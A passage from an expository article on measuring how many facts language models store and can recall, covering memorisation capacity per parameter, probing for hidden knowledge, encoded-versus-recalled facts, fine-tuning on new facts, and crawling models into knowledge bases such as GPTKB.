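where a is a fixed scale and r, the rank, sets the size of the adapter. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, measured how many bits of random strings such adapters can hold, following Morris and colleagues. These are their results for a model with 2.2 million parameters:

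| What training could change | Trainable parameters | Bits per trainable parameter |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 2.2 million | 3.95 |
| Adapter on all layers, rank 16 | 197,000 | 3.40 |
| Adapter on feed-forward layers, rank 5 | 38,000 | 3.06 |
| Adapter on all layers, rank 3 | 37,000 | 2.99 |
| Adapter on all layers, rank 1 | 12,000 | 2.39 |
| Adapter on attention layers, rank 8 | 37,000 | 2.03 |

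The first row is close to the 3.83 bits that Morris and colleagues found with 32-bit numbers. Adapters store less per parameter, probably because they can affect the output only through a network whose weights are fixed. Small adapters on the larger Qwen2.5 models stored 2.0 to 2.5 bits, and the figures were still rising when training stopped. A rank-16 adapter for a 7-billion-parameter model has about 40 million parameters, so at 2 bits each it could hold 80 million bits, or 10 megabytes.

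Tan and colleagues also put the same adapter on a pretrained network and on a randomly initialised one. The adapter stored 2.80 bits per parameter on the pretrained network but only 0.71 on the random one. However, the random network's output layer was scaled so that it could not give any token a probability above about 2%. With one trainable number added to correct the scale, the adapter stored 3.23 bits per parameter on the random network and 2.96 on the pretrained one.

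Pretraining therefore did not increase the amount of arbitrary data the adapter could store, which agrees with Heinzerling and Inui's result for whole networks. A lack of storage capacity does not explain why randomly initialised networks score very low on closed-book questions.

### Where facts sit in the network

The small network that follows the attention step in each transformer layer, known as a feed-forward layer, usually contains about two-thirds of the layer's parameters. Leaving out some constants, it computes

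output = Σᵢ f(x · kᵢ) vᵢ,

where x is the incoming vector, f is a simple function that mostly suppresses negative values, and each pair of vectors kᵢ and vᵢ consists of learned parameters. If x resembles the "key" kᵢ, the layer adds a large amount of the "value" vᵢ to its output.

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2021) found that keys respond to particular patterns in the text, while values raise the probability of words likely to come next, especially in the upper layers. In a simple case, a key might respond to text about Dante's birth, and its value might make "Florence" more likely. In practice, each layer combines many such memories, and later layers refine the result.

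*Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024) proves that a layer of this kind can store a number of associations nearly proportional to its parameter count, which agrees with the measured capacities.

Causal tracing provides further evidence. The experimenter adds noise to the vectors for the subject of a sentence so that the model no longer predicts the right answer, then restores the original values at one point in the network and checks whether the prediction recovers. In one example, adding noise to "Space Needle" cut the probability of "Seattle" from 92% to 0.1%.

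*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) applied this method to 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL. Noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single middle-layer vector at the subject's last token recovered 8.7 points. Further tests showed that much of this effect came from the feed-forward layers.

Causal tracing shows where information about the subject passes through the network, which may not be where the weights store it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reports differences between the places causal tracing identifies and the places where changing the weights changes the fact the model recalls.

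Models can also store facts outside their feed-forward layers. When Allen-Zhu and Li removed these layers, the remaining network still stored about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures. After 100 exposures, removing them lowered capacity by a factor of more than 1.5, so feed-forward layers may just learn facts faster. Tan and colleagues also found that adapters on attention layers held 2 bits per parameter, though they stored less than adapters on feed-forward layers.

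Allen-Zhu and Li report that removing the last layer of a nearly full model can destroy much more than that layer's proportional share of the knowledge, so the layers don't each hold a separate set of facts. They compare this to a combination lock, which won't open if one number is missing.

### Real facts and ordinary training

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, measured capacity using real facts from Wikidata and from a table of 10 million company records. They defined it as the largest number of facts a model could learn with at least 95% recall. Capacity again grew in proportion to model size, and a line fitted to models with up to 38 million parameters correctly predicted the capacity of one with 308 million. These model sizes exclude the parameters for the vocabulary.

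More passes through the data, or epochs, raised capacity with diminishing returns:

C = C* − α × e^(−β × epochs),

where C* is the capacity after unlimited training and α and β are constants. Capacity levelled off at about 1,000 epochs. With fewer than 35, the models could hardly learn any facts to this standard.

Lu and colleagues estimated that a model would need a trillion parameters to memorise all 15 billion Wikidata triples in 100 epochs, or about 67 parameters per triple. If storing a triple means identifying one item out of 100 million, it takes about 27 bits, so the model would store about 0.4 bits per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li measured 1 bit per parameter after the same number of exposures. Lu and colleagues' estimate is rough because it extrapolates to a model more than 3,000 times larger than any in their experiments.

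The models often stored related facts as if they were unrelated. Learning a fact in both directions, from company to registration number and back, took about as much capacity as learning two separate facts. They used less capacity when two details of the same company were closely linked, such as its type and the code for that type. As on LAMA, they could also guess some answers, such as the location of a company they had never seen when its name included a place name.

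Ordinary pretraining is much less favourable to storing facts than these experiments. Lu and colleagues trained one model on book authors and then on the longitudes of companies. Its recall of the book authors fell to zero, compared with 76.1% for a model trained only on book authors. Language models usually see different kinds of text mixed together, which should reduce this effect, but facts that appear only early in training may still be lost. Training on other tasks at the same time, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, also lowered recall.

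However, a model does not always need 1,000 exposures to store a fact. Tan and colleagues inserted random eight-digit numbers, each containing 26.4 bits of information, among the examples they used to fine-tune a Qwen2.5 model with an adapter. The adapter stored 4.5 bits of a number it had seen three times and 18.9 bits of one it had seen 12 times. The adapter had plenty of spare capacity, so the 1,000 exposures in other studies may be necessary only to fill a model close to its limit.

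Large models train on far more text than they can store. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could hold about 29 billion bits, or about 0.002 bits per training token. That capacity would have to cover grammar, general skills and any memorized passages as well as facts.

The figures of 2 and 3.6 bits per parameter are therefore ceilings that fairly small models reached after many repetitions of invented data. Multiplying them by the number of parameters in a deployed model gives a rough upper limit on what it could store, not a count of the true facts it contains. False statements take up space too, as did the biographies in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, which all described invented people.

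## Facts a model holds but does not answer

A model can store a fact and still answer a question about it incorrectly, as BART often did with SQuAD passages it had learned to restore. Closed-book tests count these wrong answers as missing facts. Most tests also word each question in only one way and grade only one answer, so they miss facts that the model would give with another wording or a second attempt.

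Researchers estimate how many stored facts a closed-book test misses by comparing its score with that of a second test that is better at detecting them. In one such test, they examine the model's internal vectors while it processes a possible answer. In another, they give the model the text that originally surrounded a fact and check whether it can continue the text. Both tests can wrongly count a fact as stored.

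### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

The main aim of *Inside-Out* was to look for hidden knowledge, meaning knowledge that researchers can read from a model's internal states but that its answers and output probabilities do not show. It defines knowledge as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. For a question q, let Ω be the set of all pairs of a right answer a and a plausible wrong answer b, and let S be any method that uses the model to score answers. The model's knowledge according to S is

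K = (1/|Ω|) Σ 1[S(q, a) > S(q, b)],

where the sum runs over the pairs in Ω, and 1[...] equals 1 if the right answer has the higher score and 0 otherwise. Random scores would give a K of about 0.5. A model has full knowledge of a fact if K is exactly 1.

The researchers tried three external scores, which use only the model's output probabilities: the probability of generating the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model calls the answer correct when asked to judge it. Their internal score came from a linear classifier trained on the model's internal vectors to tell right answers from wrong ones. If K is significantly higher with the internal score than with the best external one, the model has hidden knowledge.

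The table shows the scores from Google's Gemma 2 for the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a Volvo bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name.

| Candidate answer | Right? | Probability of generating it | Probability of judging it correct | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
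| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The two right answers and four wrong ones form eight right-wrong pairs. Only the classifier ranked all eight correctly, but it gave its top answer a probability below 0.5. K depends only on the order of the scores, so a model can have "full knowledge" of a fact by this definition even if no right answer gets a high probability.

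The study tested three open models (Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B) on roughly 1,700 questions about who a person married, who wrote a work, which company makes a product and which label represents a musician. For each question, the researchers took the model's most likely answer and sampled 1,000 more. For 64% of the questions, none of these matched the reference answer, so the researchers added it.

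K was higher for the classifier than for the best external score, for every model and every kind of question. The gap averaged 40%, and was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. These gaps are relative, so a rise in K from 0.5 to 0.7 would count as 40%, and they do not mean that models hide 40% of what they know.

The effect on the number of right answers is smaller. The models' most likely answers were right 21.2% of the time. Using the classifier to choose among 1,000 sampled answers raised this to 23.7%, and adding the reference answer to the candidates raised it to 32.0%. For about 8% of questions, then, the classifier chose a right answer that the model did not produce in 1,000 samples.

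In a stricter count, the researchers included only questions for which the model gave no right answer in 1,000 samples, had a probability below 1% of generating the reference answer, and had a K of exactly 1. These made up 7.2% of the questions. A model with probability p of giving a right answer will fail 1,000 times in a row with probability (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is about 5% when p is 0.3%. The chance of a right answer was therefore probably well under 1% for most of these questions, and asking again would be a very inefficient way to get one.

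### Whether the classifier learns the facts itself

A classifier trained on right and wrong answers might learn facts from its own training data, as OptiPrompt's vectors learned common answers on LAMA. To reduce this risk, the researchers trained it on 2,000 questions from a separate set and removed any that were also in the test. For marriages, they also removed training questions about anyone who was an answer in the test, because a question about one spouse reveals the answer to the question about the other. Training on 1,000 questions worked almost as well, which would be unlikely if the classifier succeeded by learning facts from its training data.

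Another risk is that the classifier learns to detect whether the model holds the answer to a question, rather than which answer is right. The researchers therefore trained it on questions the model had answered correctly, and paired each right answer with a wrong one sampled from the same model. The classifier also can't simply be copying the model's output probabilities, because it often gives the highest score to an answer the model almost never generates.

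These precautions do more to keep the classifier from learning individual facts than from learning general patterns. It was trained on 500 questions about manufacturers, so, like naive Bayes on LAMA, it may have learned which companies are often the right answer. But this would help much less with questions about marriages, where answers rarely repeat, and the gap appears there too.

The wrong training answers might also have differed from the right ones in style, because the researchers sampled them with a setting that makes unusual outputs more likely. A classifier that learned to score ordinary-looking names higher could then rank the reference answer above names the model invented. Luck is a less likely explanation, because the marriage questions had more than 200 different candidates each on average, and a random ranking would put the reference answer first less than 1% of the time.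 Training the same classifier on a network with random weights, the control that Zhong and colleagues used for LAMA, would help show how much the classifier learns from patterns in the answers.

The comparison also favours the classifier because it was trained on 2,000 labelled questions, while the external scores involved no training. The classifier only has to recognise a right answer, which is easier than producing one. Asking the model to judge an answer also requires only recognition, and this method gave the best external score in every case. *Inside-Out* is therefore good evidence that ordinary answering fails to reveal some stored facts, but weaker evidence about how many.

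### Encoded, recalled or missing

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, used a test that needs only a model's answers, so it also works on models whose weights are secret. Their benchmark, WikiProfile, has ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They tested 13 models and collected eight responses to each question, both with and without thinking, which is intermediate text that a model writes before its final answer.

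One fact tested is that bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again. In the first of two encoding tests, a model receives the opening of the Wikipedia article up to the words "along with bassist" and has to continue it. In the second, it receives the same passage with a question in place of the unfinished sentence. Four more questions test recall without the passage. Two ask directly for the bassist, and two reverse the question by asking which band he formed. The last four questions are multiple-choice versions of these recall questions.

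A question's grade g is the share of right answers among the responses that were clearly right or wrong. Calderon and colleagues then define

encoded: g > 0.5 on at least one of the two encoding tests;

known: g > 0.5 on all four recall questions.

They measured encoding with thinking turned off, so that a model could not work out the fact from other things it had stored. The table shows what share of all facts fell into each group for eight of the models.

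| Model | Encoded | Recalled without thinking | Recalled only with thinking | Encoded but not recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1% | 72.2% | 14.9% | 10.9% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.6% | 21.5% | 12.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6% | 65.7% | 10.3% | 19.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1% | 56.6% | 17.9% | 17.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 82.8% | 43.5% | 20.3% | 19.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 36.2% | 8.6% | 31.6% |
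| Gemma 3 4B | 42.9% | 10.4% | 3.6% | 28.9% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 13.0% |

Without thinking, Gemini 3 Pro encoded but failed to recall 25.8% of the facts, and GPT-5 encoded but failed to recall 33.7%. With thinking, these shares fell to 10.9% and 12.2%. Among the Gemma 3 models, the share of facts not encoded fell from about 86% at 1 billion parameters to 24% at 27 billion, while the share encoded but not recalled rose from 13.0% to 31.6%.

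Recall failures were more common for facts from less popular pages. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-viewed fifth of pages and 99.5% from the most-viewed fifth. Without thinking, it recalled 63.3% of the encoded facts from the least-viewed pages and 84.6% of those from the most-viewed pages. Kandpal and colleagues had found that models answer fewer questions about rarely mentioned facts, and these results suggest that strong models have stored many such facts but cannot reliably recall them.

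Reversed questions were also harder. A model trained on "A is B" often can't answer a question that starts from B, which researchers call the reversal curse. Among facts that GPT-5 had encoded, it failed at least one of the two direct questions for 17% and at least one of the two reversed questions for 26%. With thinking, these rates fell to about 5% and 7%.

Reversed multiple-choice questions were no harder than direct ones, and for nine of the 13 models they were easier. Calderon and colleagues take this as evidence that the models have stored the link in both directions. But a model could also answer a reversed multiple-choice question using a link stored in only one direction. If "Love and Money" is among the options, the model can start from the band and recall its bassist. Storage in one direction would fit Lu and colleagues' finding that learning a fact in both directions takes about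 as much capacity as learning two facts.

### How generous the encoding test is

A model has two chances to show that it has encoded a fact and needs only one success, but it must pass all four recall questions to show that it knows it. This difference alone can produce a large gap. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing any question, whether it tests encoding or recall, and that its failures are independent. It would then appear to encode

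1 − 0.1² = 99%

of the facts but know only

0.9⁴ ≈ 66%.

A third of the facts would count as recall failures, about the same share as for GPT-5 without thinking. In practice, a model that fails one question about a fact will often fail the others too, so the effect is smaller. GPT-5's 17% failure rate on the direct questions alone is probably a better estimate of how often it can't answer an ordinary question about a fact it has encoded.

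The same arithmetic exaggerates the contrast between rare and popular facts. If the chance of passing each question fell from 90% to 80%, encoding would fall from 99% to 96% and recall from 66% to 41%. So a small gap in encoding and a large gap in recall do not prove that rarity mainly affects recall.

A model could also pass the encoding test by guessing, because the passage before the missing words, which has a median length of 100 words, may contain clues. Calderon and colleagues had a language model remove facts that seemed easy to guess. They also found that the strongest models still encoded nearly all the facts when they raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.99, so occasional lucky guesses explain little. But a model could still guess the same right answer every time. Testing it on articles about events after its training ended would show how often this happens.

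The figure of over 95% also applies to facts that Calderon and colleagues chose because models were likely to have encoded them. They wanted even small models to have encoded some. They took the facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles, which developers often include in pretraining data and which other websites copy. They also dropped any fact for which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, could not produce a full set of clear questions. Even the least-viewed fifth of these pages is prominent compared with a local court record or an entry in a parts catalogue. The results therefore suggest that recall is the main limit for the strongest models on Wikipedia facts of this kind, but they do not show how many other facts those models have encoded.

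### Why thinking helps

Calderon and colleagues considered three explanations for why thinking would help a model answer a question that needs no chain of reasoning, such as who played bass in a band. Thinking might make the answers more varied, so that one is more likely to be right by chance. It might also let the model infer the fact from other facts, or help it recall a fact it has stored.

Thinking made right answers more consistent in the models trained to do it, whereas more variety would have made them less consistent. Thinking also recovered 40 to 65% of the facts these models had encoded but not recalled, compared with less than 20% of those they had not encoded. This favours better recall over inference as the explanation, though facts that a model has not encoded may also be harder to infer, since it probably knows less about the subject. For the Gemma 3 models, which had no special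 training in thinking, prompts to reason step by step made right answers less consistent, so more variety may explain much of their gain.

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Memorization*, showed one way intermediate text can help. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) to memorise several hundred Wikipedia passages, each with a label. Given a label, the model could recite most passages from the start. But when asked for a particular sentence, it got only 34.5% right, and those were mostly first sentences. Its accuracy rose to 98.5% when it recited the whole passage first.

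Reciting the passage first also helped the model answer questions about it. The model answered 26.7% of the questions correctly when given the passage's title, 59.7% when it also recited the passage first, and 73.7% when the researchers supplied the passage. Once the model has written out the passage, its attention layers can use information from any part of it. Thinking may work in a similar way, by adding related facts to the context before the model answers.

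Thinking can also cause errors. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, found that thinking produced right answers to simple factual questions that were otherwise practically unreachable, but that a model that invented a fact along the way was more likely to get the final answer wrong. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested four reasoning models on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, with and without an explicit instruction to think step by step, and concluded that by default they do not reason as well as they could when recalling facts. It also reports that reinforcement learning can teach them to recall more.

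### Facts read in a single wording

The way a model reads a fact in pretraining also affects whether it can recall it later. In an earlier experiment with invented biographies, Allen-Zhu and Li pretrained networks on 100,000 people with six details each. They fine-tuned the networks on questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half, whose biographies the networks had also read. These are the results for a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters:

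| Biographies for each person | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One wording, fixed order | 9.7% |
| Five wordings, fixed order | 41% |
| One wording, five shuffled orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, shuffled orders | 96.6% |

The network had memorised the single biographies almost perfectly, predicting the first token of each detail more than 99% of the time, but it could answer few questions about them. Over half of its right answers were birth dates, which always came straight after the name in the biographies. A larger network and more repetitions did not solve the problem.

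To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to predict a person's details from the network's internal vectors at different points in the biography. With a single fixed biography for each person, the classifier predicted the employer correctly only about 2% of the time until just before the employer's name, where its accuracy rose to nearly 100%. With varied and shuffled biographies, it was almost always right as soon as the network had read the person's name.

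In a fixed biography, the employer always follows the same birth date, city and university. The network can therefore learn that someone born on October 2, 1996 who studied at MIT works at Meta, without linking Meta to the person's name. A question contains only the name, so this association doesn't help answer it. When the order of the details varies, only the name always comes before them, and the network learns to link each detail to the name.

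The training data of real models describes many obscure subjects in only one or two wordings, which could be one reason rare facts are harder to recall. But another experiment suggests the problem is less severe in practice. Allen-Zhu and Li started with pretraining data that had one biography per person, then added 100,000 "celebrities" with five varied biographies each. Accuracy on the original people rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, even though their biographies had not changed and fine-tuning used only questions about the celebrities. Training on varied text about some people evidently led the network to store details about others in a usable form. Adding general text instead did not help.

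Mixing questions into pretraining also helped. A network trained on one biography per person, together with questions about half of the people, answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half. A network trained like BERT, by restoring masked words, had trouble with most details even when the biographies varied. It did well only when the answer was a single word or a set of independent words, such as a day, month and year. The parts of a place name such as "Bellevue, WA" are related, so the network could restore each from the other without using the person's name.

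### Fine-tuning on new facts

Fine-tuning on questions could raise a closed-book score by adding facts or by helping the model use those it already has. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, separated the two by first checking what a model knew. They put each question to Google's PaLM 2-S with ten different sets of four examples, took the most likely answer each time and sampled 16 more. They then sorted the facts into four groups:

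| Group | Definition | Share of facts |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | The most likely answer is always right | 24% |
| Maybe known | The most likely answer is sometimes right | 23% |
| Weakly known | Only sampled answers are ever right | 17% |
| Unknown | No answer is right | 36% |

A test that grades only a model's most likely answer would miss all the weakly known facts. Some of these may be lucky guesses, though, since 160 sampled answers give a model many chances to produce the right one. The unknown group may also include some hidden knowledge of the kind described in *Inside-Out*, which a model almost never generates as an answer.

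The researchers then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. It learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on new questions peaked when it had learned most of the known facts and few of the unknown ones, and then fell as it learned the rest. A simple formula described the results well, with an R² of 0.86:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u.

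Here k is the share of the fine-tuning set made up of known facts the model has learned to answer, and u is the share made up of unknown facts it has learned to answer. If half of the set is unknown, learning that half lowers accuracy by about 4.2 points, which matches the measured drop from 43.0% at the best stopping point to 38.8% after full training.

The drop came mostly from facts the model had known before fine-tuning. When the researchers fine-tuned it only on unknown facts, its accuracy on highly known facts fell from 95.6% at the best stopping point to 55.8% after full training. Learning new answers may make a model more likely to give them elsewhere. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes work in which the probability of newly learned answers rose even in unrelated contexts.

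Fine-tuning on maybe-known facts gave the best overall score, 43.6%, compared with 40.5% for highly known facts. Most of the improvement came on other maybe-known facts, where accuracy rose from 60.1% to 69.9%. On unknown facts outside the fine-tuning set, the model never scored above 3.2%, whichever facts it was trained on. These results support the view that fine-tuning mainly teaches a model to use what it learned in pretraining, though the study tested only one model. Models can still learn new facts from fine-tuning, as this one eventually learned every pair in its training set.

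Teaching a model to decline questions can widen the gap between its score and what it has stored. Gekhman and colleagues took the half of the training questions that the model didn't know and replaced their answers with "I don't know". The trained model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. It therefore answered 36.3% of all the questions correctly, down from 43.0% with ordinary training.

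These results suggest that the older comparisons with random weights may understate the gain from pretraining. T5-base answered only about a quarter of the TriviaQA questions correctly, so many of its training pairs probably contained facts it had not learned in pretraining. Repeating those pairs so many times could have damaged its recall of the facts it had learned, though keeping the best-scoring version of each network should have limited the damage.

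## Counting the facts in a whole model

WikiProfile tests models on 2,150 facts, and the largest part of LAMA has 34,039. Such tests measure what share of a chosen set a model can recall, but not how many facts it could state in total. They also miss subjects their makers did not think to ask about. To estimate a total, researchers have used the model's own answers to choose the next questions.

### From one name to 100 million triples

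Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, first did this on a very large scale, with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. They built a knowledge base called GPTKB in five steps:

1. They picked one starting subject, the American engineer Vannevar Bush.
2. They asked the model to list what it knew about him as triples, such as (Vannevar Bush, affiliation, MIT).
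3. They had the model pick out the names among its answers and skip dates and descriptive phrases.
4. They made each new name a subject in the next round. The crawl reached MIT in one step, Alan Turing in two and Kyoto in three.
5. They stopped at a depth of 10 and merged duplicates, such as the relations "isA" and "instanceOf".

The crawl prompted the model with 5.8 million names. The model returned triples for 2.9 million of them and an empty list for the rest. *GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) repeated the process with GPT-4.1, a stronger model.

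Both crawls mostly identified entities by the spelling of their names. This method treats the city of Munich and the film *Munich* as one entity, and New York City and the Big Apple as two. To address this, Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026), in *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*, built GPTKB 2.0 from GPT-5.1 and gave each entity a number and a short description. When a name comes up, a program finds the five existing entities with the most similar names. A smaller model, GPT-5-mini, then picks one of them or marks the name as a new entity.

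| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.1 (GPTKB 2.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triples | 101 million | 100 million | 38.4 million |
| Entities | 2.9 million | 6.1 million | 1.6 million |
| Triples per subject explored | 35 | 16 | 38 |
| Cost | $3,500 | $14,136 | $6,992 |
| Running time | 27 hours | 18 days | 70 days |

These totals do not show which model knows most, because none of the crawls finished. The GPT-5.1 crawl explored only about a million of its 1.6 million entities, and the rest appear only in triples about other subjects. The totals also depend on the prompt, which suggested 50 to 100 triples for very popular subjects and 5 or 10 for less popular ones. GPT-4o-mini gave 10 triples for 860,000 subjects and 50 for another 66,000.

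### How many of the triples are true

To check the GPT-4o-mini triples, Hu and colleagues used another language model to compare 1,000 of them with web search results. The model classified 31% as true, 61% as plausible but unconfirmed, 1% as implausible and 7% as false. The crawl therefore produced about 31 million triples that a web search would confirm. If all the plausible ones are also true, the total number of true triples is about 93 million.

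The same kind of check on GPT-4.1 found 75.5% of triples true, 5% plausible and 19.5% false. A manual check of 100 triples found about the same share true but only 14% false. The GPT-4.1 check had no "implausible" category and put far fewer triples under "plausible" than the GPT-4o-mini check did, so its larger share of false triples does not mean that GPT-4.1 is less accurate.

GPTKB 2.0 looks much more accurate. One of its creators checked 200 triples by hand and judged 94.5% true, and a language model with web search judged 92.8% of 1,000 true. But the language model also saw a description of each subject, written by GPT-5.1. Without the descriptions, it judged only 80.0% true and 7.7% false, as Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026) report in *GPTKB 2.0*. A description can show which of several people named John Martin a triple is about, but it can also bias the judging model towards GPT-5.1's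 account. If 80 to 94.5% of the 38.4 million triples are true, GPTKB 2.0 contains 31 to 36 million true ones.

Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*, examined 50 GPT-4.1 triples that they could not verify. In 32, the subject was real but the answer was wrong, often naming something related. For example, one triple listed William McKinley as the representative of the wrong Ohio district. Nine had subjects that were invented, ambiguous or very obscure. The other nine had odd relations, probably because the program had merged relations that it should have kept separate, so some of the errors come from the counting method.

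### Whether a crawl ends and gives the same result twice

If a model stored a limited number of facts and never made anything up, a crawl would eventually run out of new names. *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2025) tested this on three small topics: ancient Babylon, the television series *The Big Bang Theory* and the DAX 40 index of German companies. With GPT-4.1-mini and English prompts, all 30 crawls ended. The ten on Babylon took about three hours each and produced an average of 1,670 names and 11,671 triples.

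Other crawls ran until the researchers stopped them after 96 hours. In Italian, GPT-4.1-mini kept producing longer versions of names it had already given, such as "government of Elam" and then "government of Elam during the Babylonian period". Llama 4 Scout produced 2.5 million triples about Babylon in the 96 hours, most of them invented. A larger total can therefore mean that a model invented more triples.

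The largest crawl known to have ended was about Germany and used Google's Gemma 4 26B. *GPTKB Studio* (Giordano, Hu and Razniewski, 2026) reports that it took 6.3 days and produced 223,237 triples about 29,423 entities. No crawl without a topic limit has ended, and such a crawl would keep going if even one subtopic set off endless invention.

Repeated crawls produced lists of similar length but different contents. In the ten Babylon crawls, the number of names typically varied by about 12%. On average, two crawls shared a third of their combined names, or about half of each list. If every name were equally likely to appear in any crawl, this overlap would imply about 3,300 names in total, twice as many as one crawl finds. The estimate is rough because well-known names turn up more reliably than obscure ones, which lowers it, and some mismatches are only different spellings, which raises it.

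### Why the total can be too low or too high

A crawl asks about each name only once, so it can miss facts even about the subjects it explores. When Hu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini about Vannevar Bush 100 times, 52 of the answers had about 21 triples each. Together, those 52 answers contained 79 different triples, though some were rewordings. A crawl also never reaches subjects that no other answer mentions, and it leaves out facts that a model holds but does not state when asked.

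Facts about marriages show how large these gaps can be. If A is married to B, then B is married to A, but Ghosh and colleagues found both directions for only 16% of the GPT-4.1 marriage triples. When they asked the model directly for 100 of the missing triples, it gave the right spouse for 9, no answer for 13 and a made-up answer for the other 78.

False triples, by contrast, inflate the total. The model may have stored some of them and made up others while answering. GPT-4o-mini, for instance, produced a series of fictional characters with names like "Agent 71" and "Agent 72".

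Duplicates also raise the total, because a crawl queries the model about each version of a name separately. The GPT-5.1 crawl found 2.3 million different names for its 1.6 million entities. Counting each spelling separately gave the eurozone 365 members, compared with 30 in GPTKB 2.0 and 21 in reality. GPTKB 2.0 still has some duplicates, and about 9% of the mergers of differently spelled names were wrong.

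A model can also produce some true triples without storing them separately. The GPT-4.1 crawl has 6.6 million triples that state what kind of thing something is and 1.9 million that name its country. A model can often infer these from a name or another fact. For example, if it knows that a county is in Florida, it can infer that the county is in the United States.

### Estimating what a model has not listed yet

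Ecologists have a similar problem when they estimate how many species live in a forest from those they have seen. If they saw many species only once, they have probably missed many more. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to language models in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, using a method called KnowSum. They asked each model 30,000 times for 20 mathematical theorems. They checked the answers against Wikipedia and two mathematical reference sites, and merged names that led to the same page.

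Let n₁ be the number of theorems that appeared once, n₂ the number that appeared twice, and so on. Suppose that a theorem appears λ times on average in a sample of this size, and that the researchers then take a further sample t times as large. The chance that they miss the theorem at first and then find it is

e^(−λ) × (1 − e^(−tλ)).

Writing this as a series in λ and adding up over all theorems gives an estimate that uses only the observed counts:

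unseen ≈ t n₁ − t² n₂ + t³ n₃ − …

This works well when t is small. But Li and colleagues used t = 100, which multiplies n₂ by 10,000 and n₃ by a million, so chance variation in the counts would swamp the result. They therefore used a smoothed version that stops after k terms and shrinks each one:

unseen ≈ Σ hₛ nₛ, for s from 1 to k, with hₛ = −(−t)ˢ × P(B ≥ s).

B is the number of successes in k independent trials, each with a 1/(t + 1) chance of success. With t = 100 and k = 6, this becomes

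5.8 n₁ − 14.3 n₂ + 19.0 n₃ − 14.2 n₄ + 5.7 n₅ − 0.9 n₆.

If the six counts are 100, 60, 45, 35, 30 and 25, the formula predicts about 225 unseen theorems. If ten of the theorems that appeared twice had appeared only once, it would predict about 425. So even the smoothed estimate is very sensitive to small changes in the counts.

These are some of the results. For diseases, the researchers asked for 50 names 3,000 times and checked them against a medical database.

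| Model | Theorems found | Estimated total | Diseases found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 1,432 | 1,706 | 1,777 | 7,564 |
| Llama 3 3B | 1,035 | 1,331 | 1,374 | 3,002 |
| GPT-3.5 | 868 | 1,064 | 523 | 706 |
| GPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 | 589 | 1,096 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 444 | 1,162 | 763 | 763 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 120 | 201 | 213 | 686 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet is a much stronger model than the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3, so it is unlikely to know of fewer theorems. It more likely scored low because it kept giving the same famous ones. Clearer instructions and more random sampling also raised the estimates. KnowSum therefore estimates how many names a model would eventually give in reply to a particular prompt, which can be far fewer than it knows. A model can also name a theorem without knowing its content.

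Li and colleagues tested the method by hiding part of their data and predicting how many new theorems the hidden part contained. The predictions were close, but the hidden part was at most three times as large as the visible part, far short of the factor of 100 in the table. Some of the published estimates also contradict each other. For Mistral 7B, the estimated number of diseases of particular parts of the body (1,723) is higher than the estimated number of diseases of all kinds (1,276), even though the second category includes the first.

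### From a score to bits

A benchmark score can also give a minimum for how much information a model has about the answers. Suppose each question has M equally likely answers and the model gets a share e of the questions wrong. Without the model, a person who doesn't know the answer lacks log₂ M bits. According to Fano's inequality, a result from information theory, someone who sees the model's answer still lacks at most

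H(e) + e log₂(M − 1) bits,

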